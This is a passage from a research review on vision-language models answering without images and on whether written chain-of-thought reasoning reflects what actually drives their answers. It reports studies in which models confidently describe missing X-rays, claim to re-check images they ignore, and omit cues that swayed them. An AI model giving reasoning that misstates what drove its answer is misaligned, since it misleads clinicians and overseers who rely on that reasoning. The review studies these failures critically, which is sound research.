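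(43.8 − 22) / (61.5 − 22) = 0.55

So GPT-5.1 kept a little over half of its above-chance accuracy. The same correction makes a bigger difference for Gemini 3 Pro:

| MicroVQA | Without images | With images | Ratio | Ratio above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.22 |

Gemini 3 Pro may depend more on the images than the other two models do, or it may have declined more often to pick an option when no image was shown. The counts fit either explanation.

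Chance also weakens the study's claim that, for every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the extra accuracy the images added. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Guessing gets about half of them right, so the images can add at most the other half. On MicroVQA, the claim still holds narrowly for GPT-5.1 when chance is subtracted. The model scored 21.8 points above chance without images, and the images added 17.7 points.

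The share of accuracy that survives without the image depends heavily on the benchmark. Ahmed and colleagues repeated the test on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which are newer than those in the *Mirage* study. On average, images raised accuracy from 57% to only 60% on MicroVQA, but from 12% to 89% on questions about scanned documents. Most of these models were limited to 128 tokens per answer, which left little room to reason about what they saw, so the gain from images might be larger with longer answers.

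To test how well a model can answer from the wording of questions alone, Asadi and colleagues removed the images from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, and trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of its questions and answers. On new questions from the benchmark, the model outperformed every leading vision-language model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

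The comparison shows that a description of a missing X-ray can be right more often than chance, because the question and its answer options narrow down what the X-ray is likely to show. It doesn't show that other models use the same clues, since they weren't trained on 100,000 earlier questions from the same source. The comparison is also unfair to the radiologists, who hadn't studied those questions either.

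### The same lesion under different instructions

Asadi and colleagues next told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did worse in 23 subjects when told to guess and better in five. Neither version of the test contained visual information, so the difference must come from the instructions.

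Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has two ways of working. Told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the explicit clues in the question. Otherwise it behaves as if the image were there, which brings in associations that the cautious approach leaves out. Ahmed and colleagues suggest how this could happen. Suppose that a model without an image averages over the images that its training makes likely for the question:

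P(answer | question, no image) ≈ Σ P(answer | question, image) × P(image | question)

If most pictures that accompany a question show a broken wrist, the model will describe a broken wrist when the picture is missing. This would also explain why Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed so much disease when Asadi and colleagues asked it about missing medical images, since people tend to publish images that show something noteworthy.

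The drop could have simpler explanations. The instruction to guess also asked for a written reason, and it contradicted the rest of the prompt, which told the model to answer from the image. Asadi and colleagues also tested only one model this way. The drop is good evidence that instructions matter, but weak evidence that the model has two separate ways of working. People who build benchmarks often tell a model to guess in order to find questions that don't need the image. Whatever caused the drop, this method will miss some of those questions.

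A different instruction can make models much better at noticing that something is wrong. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models on questions paired with the right image, a black image or one of two kinds of unrelated image. Their mirage rate is a share of all inputs, and since a quarter of the inputs had the right image, it can't exceed 75%. Multiplying by 4/3 gives the rate among the inputs without a valid image. For the three newest models, the results are:

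| | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that asks the model to classify the image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |

The columns measure slightly different things. The first counts answers that express no uncertainty, and its figures are probably too high because the judge saw only the text. The second counts how often the model labelled a wrong or black image as related to the question. Even so, the second column shows that these models can usually tell when an image is missing or wrong, though they seldom mention it unprompted. Unlike these models, the patients with Anton's syndrome kept insisting that they could see when an examiner questioned them. Several weaker models had high rates under both prompts.

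The choice of substitute also affects the result, as it does when researchers ablate a component. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages for 74% of black images, 38% of wrong images from the same field and 24% of wrong images from another field. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) adds noise to medical images in steps and tests whether models keep answering past the point where the image should no longer be useful. MedGemma's mirage rate on one set of images ranged from 44% to 85%, depending on how the paper defined that point.

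### Why training allows mirages

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way these models learn. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the correct answer. In the ideal case, a model that uses the image does better than one that ignores it by

H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

where H measures how uncertain the answer still is. The difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" 90% of the time, the uncertainty before looking is only 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if the answers are evenly split. Even a perfect view of the image can't gain the model more than that. When the wording makes answers predictable, training therefore gives a model little reason to look.

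Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so training never penalises a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by training copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different mixtures of examples. Training on questions with the right images raised the mirage rate for black and wrong images from 45% to 96%. When they added black images and taught the model to refuse them, mirages on black images disappeared, but the rate for wrong images was still 92%. This copy had learned to recognise black images but not to check whether an image matched the question. Adding wrong images as well reduced the overall rate to 6%, but the model then refused to answer 22% of questions with the right image.

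### A cleaned benchmark that scores below chance

Asadi and colleagues propose to repair existing benchmarks with a method called B-Clean. Each model in a comparison first answers all the questions without seeing the images. The researchers then delete every question that at least one of the models got right, and test the models on the rest with the images included. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this left 240 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions.

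B-Clean removes a question if any of three models answers it correctly without the image, so lucky guesses alone would remove about half the questions. If each model has a 22% chance of guessing correctly, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.78³ = 0.53. B-Clean removed 77%, so some questions can be answered from the text, but the method also discards many that need the image. When Ahmed and colleagues applied the rule to five models, it flagged 61% of multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 70% expected from five random guessers, partly because GPT-5.5 returned nothing for most questions without an image. Among open-ended questions that couldn't be answered with "yes" or "no", where guesses are rarely correct, the rule flagged 17.5%.

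On the cleaned MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, well below the 22% expected from random guessing. Random guessing on 240 questions would score that low only about 1% of the time.

The selection rule can produce this result by itself. Every question that remains is one that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image. If it gives the same answer again when it has the image, it is certain to be wrong again. Suppose that the image tells it nothing, that it repeats its earlier answer on a share *s* of the questions, and that it guesses afresh on the others:

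expected score = (1 − *s*) × 22%

With *s* at 30%, the expected score is 15.4%, exactly what GPT-5.1 got. But this score doesn't measure how well GPT-5.1 sees, because a model that learned something from the images but repeated itself more often could get the same score. The cleaned set may also contain a high proportion of questions with a wrong answer key or a very tempting wrong option, since all three models would tend to miss those.

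The scores on the cleaned MMMU-Pro, however, indicate that GPT-5.1 used the image on many questions. It got 67.1% of the remaining questions right with images, though none of the three models had answered any of them correctly without images. Guessing would get about 25% right, and a second attempt without images might have done somewhat better, but it would hardly have reached 67.1%.

Asadi and colleagues also report that cleaning changed the ranking of the models on two of the three benchmarks. Both times GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, but they finished only one or two points apart on about 430 and 510 questions, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

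*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a more careful rule for screening legal questions. A model sees only the four answer options, eight times in shuffled order, and the researchers reject the question if the model picks the right answer at least five times. A model guessing at random would do so only 2.7% of the time. The reported results also exclude the model used to select the questions, so they aren't subject to the below-chance effect in the same way.

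### Swapping the image midway through reasoning

Mirages can't show whether a model uses an image when it has one. To test that, researchers can block information from passing from the image to the text, a method called attention knockout, or change the image and see whether the reasoning changes too. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) changes the image, using classic visual illusions, and reports that many models give the same answer after the edit. But models have probably read about famous illusions many times, so questions about them are unusually easy to answer from memory.

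Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, changed the image while the model was reasoning. They made 800 pairs of nearly identical pictures, mostly for maths problems, with different correct answers. A model first reasons about one picture. The researchers then add a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", replace the picture with its partner and let the model continue. A model that does check the image again should detect the difference and give the new picture's answer.

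Most models in the study did far worse after the swap. The table gives their accuracy without a swap, after a swap in the middle of the reasoning, and after a swap followed by a message from the user telling the model to look again:

| | No swap | Swap during reasoning | Swap, then user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
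| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The new pictures were not much harder than the old ones, since accuracy on the two sets differed by at most 6.3 points when the models saw each on its own. The wording of the added sentence made little difference. When Shi and colleagues waited until the models wrote such a sentence themselves before swapping the picture, the results were about the same or worse.

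"Thinking" models, which companies train to reason at length, lost more accuracy than the "Instruct" versions in every family where Shi and colleagues compared the two. Length itself seems to be part of the cause, because accuracy fell further when the researchers kept a longer initial portion of the original reasoning before the swap. So if a model writes that it has looked at the left lung base again and the shadow is still there, that is poor evidence that it looked again, especially late in a long chain of reasoning.

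After the swap, the models tended to give the answer that fitted the first image, so their earlier text must have contained information from it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the reasoning was independent of the image from the start. In ordinary use the image doesn't change, and text that a model generated with the image as input is usually a good guide to what the image shows, so relying on that text is a mistake here only because the researchers swapped the image.

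Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to attention. In one layer of the largest Thinking model, the attention score for the image rose by 1.07 after the model's own "let me check" and by 2.21 after the user's request. But the score was lower before the user's request, so the final scores were closer, at 2.41 and 2.85. In another layer, the final scores were almost identical, at 1.20 and 1.21. Such small differences seem unlikely to explain why accuracy was 34% in one case and 85% in the other.

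A better test is to change the attention directly. Doubling Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's attention to the image after the swap raised its accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%, recovering a little under half of what it had lost. So too little attention to the image is only part of the cause. All of these models are open ones, because the test requires editing a model's reasoning and letting it continue, which the commercial services didn't allow.

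### Continuing without the image, or stopping early

In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed the image partway through a model's reasoning. They gave QVQ-72B, an open reasoning model, maths problems with pictures, excluding the 30.9% that it could solve from the text alone. They cut off its reasoning at one of eight points and had it finish without the picture. The model scored 43.1% with the picture throughout and still scored 40.9% when they removed it halfway, but removing it early lowered the score by about 20 points.

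They call this growing reliance on text "visual forgetting", though the model may have kept the information it needs by writing it down. Someone who copies the measurements from a diagram can finish the calculation without it. The model may also have reached its answer by the halfway point. The large loss from early removal shows that the first part of the reasoning depends on the picture, and the rest can then depend on it indirectly, through the text.

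That works only if the text is accurate and complete. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, stopped three models at different points in their reasoning and made them answer immediately. Some reasoning helped, but on two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, accuracy peaked partway through and then fell by more than 2%. GPT-5 classified the mistakes of one model, Vision-R1, and attributed 55% to misreading the image and 33% to faulty logic.

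Tian and colleagues also report that about a third of the misreadings were recoverable, meaning that the model would have given the right answer if stopped at at least one earlier point. This measure, which they call loose, overstates the damage from long reasoning, because a model that keeps changing its answer to a multiple-choice question will sometimes be right by luck. The fall in overall accuracy doesn't have this problem, but it is small.

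They then tried to reverse the effect by showing the model the image again at four points in its reasoning, or by inserting sentences such as "I need to see the image". Both methods increased attention to the image and improved accuracy. Shi and colleagues, however, found that such sentences don't make a model look at the image properly. The findings seem to conflict, but a brief glance may be enough to correct a misread number and not enough to overturn a finished argument about a different picture.

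Researchers are still trying to fix the problem through training. *Remember-R1* (2026), for example, rewards models for continuing to use visual evidence as they reason. It is less clear how much this could help on ordinary questions. In Tian and colleagues' tests, showing the image again raised accuracy only about 1.5% over normal reasoning, a small gain compared with the 55 points the largest Thinking model lost when its picture changed.

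## Altering the written reasoning

When Shi and colleagues changed a picture midway through models' reasoning, most models kept to the answer that their earlier text supported, so the text seems to strongly influence the answer. Researchers can measure that influence by leaving the input unchanged, damaging the text and checking whether the answer changes.

### How the tests work

In the earlier example, the model's written reasoning goes from a shadow at the base of the left lung, to a hidden corner between the diaphragm and the ribs, to an effusion. Researchers can delete the sentence about the hidden corner and have the model answer from what remains. If the model still diagnoses an effusion, it didn't need that sentence, at least while it had the others.

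Researchers can also insert an error, for example by changing the sentence to say that the corner is clearly visible. If the diagnosis stays the same, either the model isn't basing the diagnosis on the text or it has corrected the error without writing the correction down. Researchers can also force an early answer by cutting the text off after the first sentence. If the early answer matches the later one, the model could have reached it without the rest of the text.

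Researchers can also plant a cue in the input and let the model write its own reasoning. For example, they might add a note that the referring doctor suspects an effusion. If the note changes the diagnosis, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. This tests whether the written reasoning includes something that influenced the answer, while deletions, errors and early answers test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning.

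Two papers from 2023 made these tests standard. Turpin and colleagues gave models example multiple-choice questions in which the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter when it was wrong, and justified it with reasoning that never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by up to 36% (recounted in Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*). Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning itself. When they deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, the model still answered 12. Later models mention cues more often, but not reliably. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) put an answer in the prompt and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

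Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not an adequate explanation unless other tests support it. They say that changing a step in a faithful chain should be able to change the answer, that the answer should depend on the steps and not on something else, and that the chain should include every critical cause. They prefer the steps to be logically correct but don't require it, since a model may really have reasoned badly. They classified 1,000 papers that used chains of thought, and 14 of the 35 medical papers relied on the chain as an account of what happens inside the model.

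### When deleting a sentence changes nothing

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. On 486 medical questions, a deletion changed Claude Opus 4.6-R's answer less than 2% of the time. They call reasoning "decorative" when deletions rarely change the answer.

Redundancy could produce the same result. In one answer, the model diagnosed a cholesterol embolism after a heart procedure, citing a mottled rash on the feet, kidney injury and a raised count of one kind of white blood cell. The rash and kidney injury support the diagnosis without the blood count, so deleting the count could leave the answer unchanged even if the model had used all three findings.

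Results from another model, Kimi-K2.5, confirm that this can happen. Kimi solved 96% of a set of school maths problems when it wrote out its reasoning and 2% when it didn't, so it needed the text. Yet deleting a single sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding" and conclude that the particular steps are arbitrary, but each step may matter and still be easy to reconstruct from the steps around it. Barez and colleagues point out that self-repair inside a model can hide a step's role in the same way.

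As expected, deletions changed the answer more often when the evidence was less redundant. Basu and Chakraborty wrote short reviews that contained either one clear signal or two conflicting ones, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. The share of deletions that changed the answer rose from 3% with one signal to 35% with conflicting signals for Claude Opus, and from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2. An X-ray with one subtle sign of fluid is therefore a better test of a model's reasoning than one with five obvious signs.

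Some models depended much more on individual sentences in their reasoning. Deleting one changed o4-mini's answer 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks, and DeepSeek-R1-32B's 91% of the time in maths. Basu and Chakraborty attribute this to reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which both models received. But they classified Grok-4's reasoning mode as lacking this training based on its behaviour, without information from its developer, so that part of their comparison is circular.

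### The last line of the text

Inserting errors avoids some of the trouble with redundancy, because a false statement can conflict with the remaining text. But the result depends on where the error goes. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models worked solutions to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and corrupted a third of each solution at a time. Corrupting the last third cut Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it.

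Corrupting the last third of these solutions lowered accuracy by 76 points, but it also changed the number in the closing line, such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia removed that line and corrupted the rest of the last third, accuracy fell by only 4 points, so the larger drop doesn't show that the important reasoning comes last.

He then combined correct and corrupted reasoning with correct and wrong last lines. Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy was:

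| | Correct last line | Wrong last line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The last line has the larger effect, as Garcia says, but the reasoning also affects the answer. When the last line was wrong, correct reasoning raised accuracy from 2% to 40%, so the model sometimes followed the steps instead of the last line. A study that corrupted the reasoning but always left the correct answer at the end would have missed this effect almost completely.

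The effect was weaker in larger models. When given correct reasoning with a wrong last line, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer every time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 30% of the time and Qwen 2.5-32B 1% of the time. Size may not explain the whole difference, because the 7B model was given a more strongly worded wrong line than the two larger models.

Garcia's models also read solutions that came with the benchmark, and a model may treat supplied text differently from its own. Barez and colleagues raise the related objection, which applies to all tests of this kind, that edited text may be so unlike anything the model would write that its reaction reveals little about its ordinary reasoning. For example, when Garcia replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", Qwen 2.5-7B gave answers with the wrong sign on 94 of 100 problems.

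### The reasoning horizon

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer weakened. They start with the margin, which is the score of the correct answer minus the score of its strongest rival, adjusted for how widely each model's scores vary. The loss is then:

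loss = 100 × (margin with clean text − margin with corrupted text) / |margin with clean text|

The loss is the percentage by which a model's margin, its preference for the correct answer, shrinks when its written reasoning is made wrong and incomplete. If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75. Llama-3.1-8B had an average loss of 84.3 on a set of logic puzzles, so its answers depended heavily on the written reasoning. Gemma-2-9B solved 99% of the same puzzles and had an average loss of −52.5, which means its preference for the correct answer grew by about half when its reasoning was altered.

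Ye and colleagues found that, in all three models they tested, corrupting a step did the most damage 70–85% of the way through the chain. They call this point the "reasoning horizon" and describe the later steps as formatting after the fact, since corrupting those had little effect or even strengthened the correct answer.

Every chain has some step where an error does the most harm, so only the steep fall in harm after that step is informative. Even that fall may not mean the later reasoning is false, because a late corruption leaves nearly all of the clean text in place, and that text may already contain the result. Someone who has written down the total of a sum no longer needs the closing remarks. In the maths problems, the horizon was at step 5 of 6, which is in the last third of the chain. Garcia also found the greatest sensitivity there, so the horizon may partly mark where the result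 appears. A doctor can conclude from the horizon that the diagnosis probably doesn't depend on the last quarter of a model's reasoning about an X-ray, but not that this part is false.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

Forcing an early answer tests whether a model could have stopped sooner. *Reasoning Theater*, a 2026 study by Goodfire, a company that examines the inner workings of AI models, combined this test with two others on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At each point in the reasoning, the researchers made the model answer immediately, used a probe to predict its final answer from its internal states, and had another language model guess that answer from the text so far.

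On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recalling facts, the probe and the forced answers were well above chance from the start, while the reader of the text took longer to reach similar accuracy. For one history question, the probe predicted the answer with high confidence before the model had written anything, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the options several times. Goodfire calls such text "performative", without implying that the model deceives anyone. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, all three measures started low and rose together, as expected if the model works out the answer as it writes.

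The best probe matched the model's final answer 88% of the time on MMLU-Redux, averaged over all points in the reasoning. It combined information from many positions in the text. Probes that used a single position never exceeded 32%, where chance is 25%. A flexible probe might compute part of the answer itself, so the forced answers are an important check.

Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 33% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. Much of the text on easy questions was therefore not needed to reach the answer.

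However, the written reasoning does partly reflect what happens inside the model. The conference version of *Reasoning Theater* reports that words signaling a change of course, such as "wait" or "aha", occur almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. Goodfire's summary adds that an individual "wait" doesn't reliably coincide with a shift. Such words are a sign that the model was uncertain about the question, but they don't show that it changed its answer at that moment.

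In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether a probe could predict a model's answer from the last token before any reasoning. They used five small models and yes-or-no tasks. Given one case where the model later answered "yes" and one where it answered "no", the probe ranked them correctly about 99% of the time when the task was to judge whether a statement contains an anachronism, but only 69–88% of the time for logical deduction. Deduction was also the task where writing out the reasoning helped most, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%.

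Cox and colleagues then pushed the model's internal states towards the opposite answer while it was reasoning. The answer changed in more than half of cases, more often than after a push of equal size in a random direction. Sometimes the model invented facts to support the new answer, much as the split-brain patient did when he explained the shovel. At other times it gave correct facts and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. But because the push continued throughout the reasoning, the experiment doesn't show that the state before the reasoning had already determined the answer.

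Timing alone can mislead. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked at every step whether a model's internal states favoured the correct answer and whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps across nine models, and 58% of the mismatches came at steps where the internal preference hardly moved. Li and colleagues interpret these as steps written after the model had settled on its answer. However, the text counts as having reached the answer as soon as it mentions it, even as one option among several, so some mismatches may not reflect an early decision. This might also explain why agreement was lowest where reasoning helps most, a finding that seems to conflict with the results from Goodfire and Cox and colleagues.

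Their better evidence is that replacing the text at these steps changed final accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Along with the tokens Goodfire saved, this result is good evidence that models write a lot of text their answers don't need. It also supports the critics of Barez and colleagues who argue that models need their written reasoning on hard problems, where the text becomes part of the computation. Barez and colleagues accept that faithfulness should be judged task by task. For X-rays, that probably means expecting less from the written reasoning when the diagnosis is obvious.

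### Corrupting what the model looks at as it reasons

Some vision-language models can zoom in on part of an image while they reason, so their chains contain small pictures as well as sentences. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, damaged each separately. They replaced the zoomed-in pictures with crops from elsewhere in the same image, or had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the text. On V* Bench, which asks about small objects in large photographs, accuracy changed by the following number of percentage points:

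| | Wrong crops | Mistakes in the text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.1 | −13.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −1.6 | −8.2 |
| Model retrained by Liu and colleagues | −3.7 | −17.8 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence in their reasoning. But the full photograph stayed in the input, so a model given a useless crop could still get the information from the original. The result shows that the models barely need the crops, but they may still rely on the full photograph.

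The original crops also weren't very informative. From the crops alone, GPT-4o answered correctly 59% of the time with DeepEyes's and 41% with Pixel-Reasoner's. Replacing one uninformative crop with another can't do much harm. Liu and colleagues trace the poor crops to training that rewarded the models for zooming in, whether or not they zoomed in on the right thing. After they retrained a model to choose small crops that contained the answer, GPT-4o's score rose to 76%, and wrong crops did more damage.

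Even in the retrained model, mistakes in the text did almost five times as much damage as crops of the wrong place. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a false sentence points to a wrong answer, while a crop of the wrong place just fails to help. A closer comparison would pair a sentence that calls a red car blue with a crop in which the car has been recolored blue.

### True descriptions and wrong answers

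Editing can also make a chain more accurate. Uppaal and colleagues had a second model check each perception step against the image, and made the first model rewrite those that were untrue. They then measured the share of untrue perception steps and the accuracy of the final answers separately. For ThinkLite-VL on a test of visual details, the results were:

| | Untrue perception steps | Correct answers |
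|---|---|---|
| No checking | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet checks | 1.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B checks | 2.1% | 32.0% |

Both checkers removed most of the false descriptions, but answer accuracy rose with one and fell with the other, so correcting what a model writes about an image doesn't reliably correct its answer. Another Claude model scored the steps, so its scores may favour Claude's corrections. Nearly two thirds of the original answers were wrong, although fewer than a tenth of the perception steps were untrue, so many errors probably came from faulty inferences or details the model never mentioned.

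Some chains had the opposite fault, a false description followed by a correct answer. The model may have represented the detail correctly and used it for the answer, even though it described the detail wrongly. The resemblance to KF, who learned normally although his short-term memory was badly impaired, may therefore be superficial.

### Models that break their own rules

A model can also contradict its own reasoning when no one has edited it. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) took black-and-white drawings and coloured in between 0% and 100% of each object. They asked five models what share of an object must be red for it to count as red, and what colour the object in the picture was. If a model sets the threshold at 50%, it should call an apple that is 30% red "white".

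GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases involving objects with a typical colour. In one response it set a threshold of 50%, noted that the apple was mostly white, and answered "red". Poor perception doesn't explain this, because its estimates of how much of an object was coloured were close to the truth. The same argument doesn't rule out poor perception for GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, which tended to overestimate the coloured area.

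Nemitz and colleagues contrast the models with 173 people who, they say, follow their rules but overestimate how much colour they see. This seems too generous to the people. Those asked for a rule at the start said on average that an object must be 60% coloured, but they began to name the colour at about 33%. The research Nemitz and colleagues cite finds that people overestimate such areas by 10–20%, which is too little to explain the difference, and they didn't ask these participants for estimates.

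The more convincing difference is that people treated drawings of familiar objects and abstract shapes alike, whereas the models followed their rules less often for objects in their usual colours than for shapes with a similar amount of colour and outline. The gap was 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25–32 for the others. Four of the five models also named the usual colour for 15–25% of objects drawn without any colour. A model's stored knowledge of an object's usual colour seems to affect its answer without going through the rule it has just written. In the same way, a model might write a sensible criterion for an enlarged heart and then diagnose one because the patient is old.

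### Cues in the picture and cues in the text

If something other than the written reasoning affects the answer, the reasoning should at least mention it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking the model about the colour of a shape and adding cues that endorsed a wrong option. The cues were marks on the image, a written hint, or both. The researchers kept only scenes where the model had answered correctly without cues.

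With marks alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the endorsed wrong answer in 44 of 50 scenes, and in 40 of those 44 its reasoning didn't mention the marks. Adding the written hint raised the errors to 49 but cut silent errors, in which the reasoning mentioned neither cue, to 6. A test that counted only silent errors would have recorded a big improvement, although the model was misled more often. Two of the other three models showed the same pattern with shapes, but on recoloured photographs silent errors rose in all four models.

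Most of the added honesty concerned the written hint. Of the 49 explanations for wrong answers, 35 mentioned only that hint, and just 8 mentioned the marks. Asking the model to give visual evidence and acknowledge any cues didn't reliably help. In one comparison, it eliminated the silent errors but left the model wrong in 39 of 40 scenes.

The errors with marks alone are the closest parallel to blindsight so far. The model changed its answer to the marked option, so information about which option was marked must have affected the answer, yet the reasoning rarely mentioned the marks. Rahimiakbar and colleagues didn't ask the model to identify the marks, so they can't tell whether it could have reported them. A forced-choice test of which option was marked, like those D.B. took, would help answer that.

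Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating reasoning as unfaithful whenever it omits a cue. A short text can't include everything that happens in a large network, so reasoning that omits a cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In some models, other tests found more than half of the chains that failed the cue test to be faithful. Letting models generate more text also made them mention hints much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

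Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning without being mentioned in it. Suppose a note about a suspected effusion leads a model to write that there is a shadow at the left base, and that sentence leads to the diagnosis. Deleting the sentence might change the diagnosis, so the written reasoning would pass that test even though it never mentions the note.

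Barez and colleagues reply that cue tests may overstate the problem, but that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. They require a chain of thought to report only the important causes, not every internal computation, and a note that reverses a diagnosis is surely an important cause. If the X-ray in the example shows no shadow, the sentence is also false, which is worse than being incomplete. A doctor who reads it will think the diagnosis came from the image.

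### Do the two kinds of damage form a double dissociation?

Without an image, models can still reason fluently but often describe things that aren't there. When they have the image but the text contains mistakes, they often give wrong answers. Although these two kinds of damage seem to have opposite effects, most of these experiments can't establish a double dissociation, because they measure only the final answer and a double dissociation requires two tasks. They can show that a particular error in the text does more harm than a particular change to the visual evidence, but not that either one spares an ability that the other impairs.

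The sizes of the two effects can't be compared, because damage to an image and damage to a text have no common unit. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a subtler mistake in the text or a more misleading crop might have reversed the result.

Adding a second score wouldn't be enough, because researchers who insert a contradiction and then rate the text's coherence are rating their own edit. They could instead ask the model what the image shows and test whether it can draw conclusions from statements they supply. A model without an image would probably fail the question about the image and pass the inference test. But a model with a corrupted chain of reasoning might well pass both. If it concludes that there is no fluid from a false statement that the corner of the lung is clear, its inference is still sound.

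One intervention takes away the model's input and the other gives it false information, but neither damages the model. A healthy radiologist would show much the same pattern if someone turned off the screen, or left it on and handed over a colleague's mistaken notes, and that wouldn't show that the radiologist reasons independently of sight. To demonstrate a double dissociation, researchers would have to damage the model itself, so that one altered copy could no longer tell what an X-ray shows but still drew sound conclusions from written findings, while another could still tell what an X-ray shows but no longer drew sound conclusions from written findings.

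## Reading and swapping the model's internal visual states

To tell whether damage has impaired a model's perception or its reasoning, researchers need a measure of perception that doesn't depend on the model's words. Probes can provide one, because a probe may find the right answer in the model's internal states even when the written answer is wrong. Forced choices did the same for blindsight patients, though the comparison isn't exact. The patient G.Y. made his choices himself, whereas a probe is a separate program that researchers train on labelled examples.

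### Where probes beat answers

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained probes at three points in several vision-language models: on the output of the vision encoder, after the small network that converts visual features for the language model, and on the language model's output. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, they found:

| | Probe on encoder | Probe after conversion | Probe on language model | Written answer | Chance |
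|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% | 6.6% |
| Counting up to four | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 25% |
| Position of objects | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 25% |

Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the model captures dog breeds well but loses this information in the language model. They suspect that its training is the cause, because only 0.17% of the examples that taught it to answer questions about images concerned dog breeds. But a probe trained on labelled photographs learns which features go with which breed name, and the model may never have learned this. Someone who knows nothing about dogs can see that two dogs differ without being able to name either breed.

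For positions, the order is reversed, and the written answers are more accurate than the probe on the encoder. The language model gets all its information about the picture through the encoder. It also isn't guessing from the wording, because a language model without images scored 25.6% on the same questions, about chance. The encoder's output must therefore contain information about position that the probe missed. The probe read an average over all the image patches, which removes much of the information about where things are. A failed probe is weak evidence that information is absent, so this result gives little support to Chandhok and colleagues' claim that the encoder is to blame for the poor results on position.

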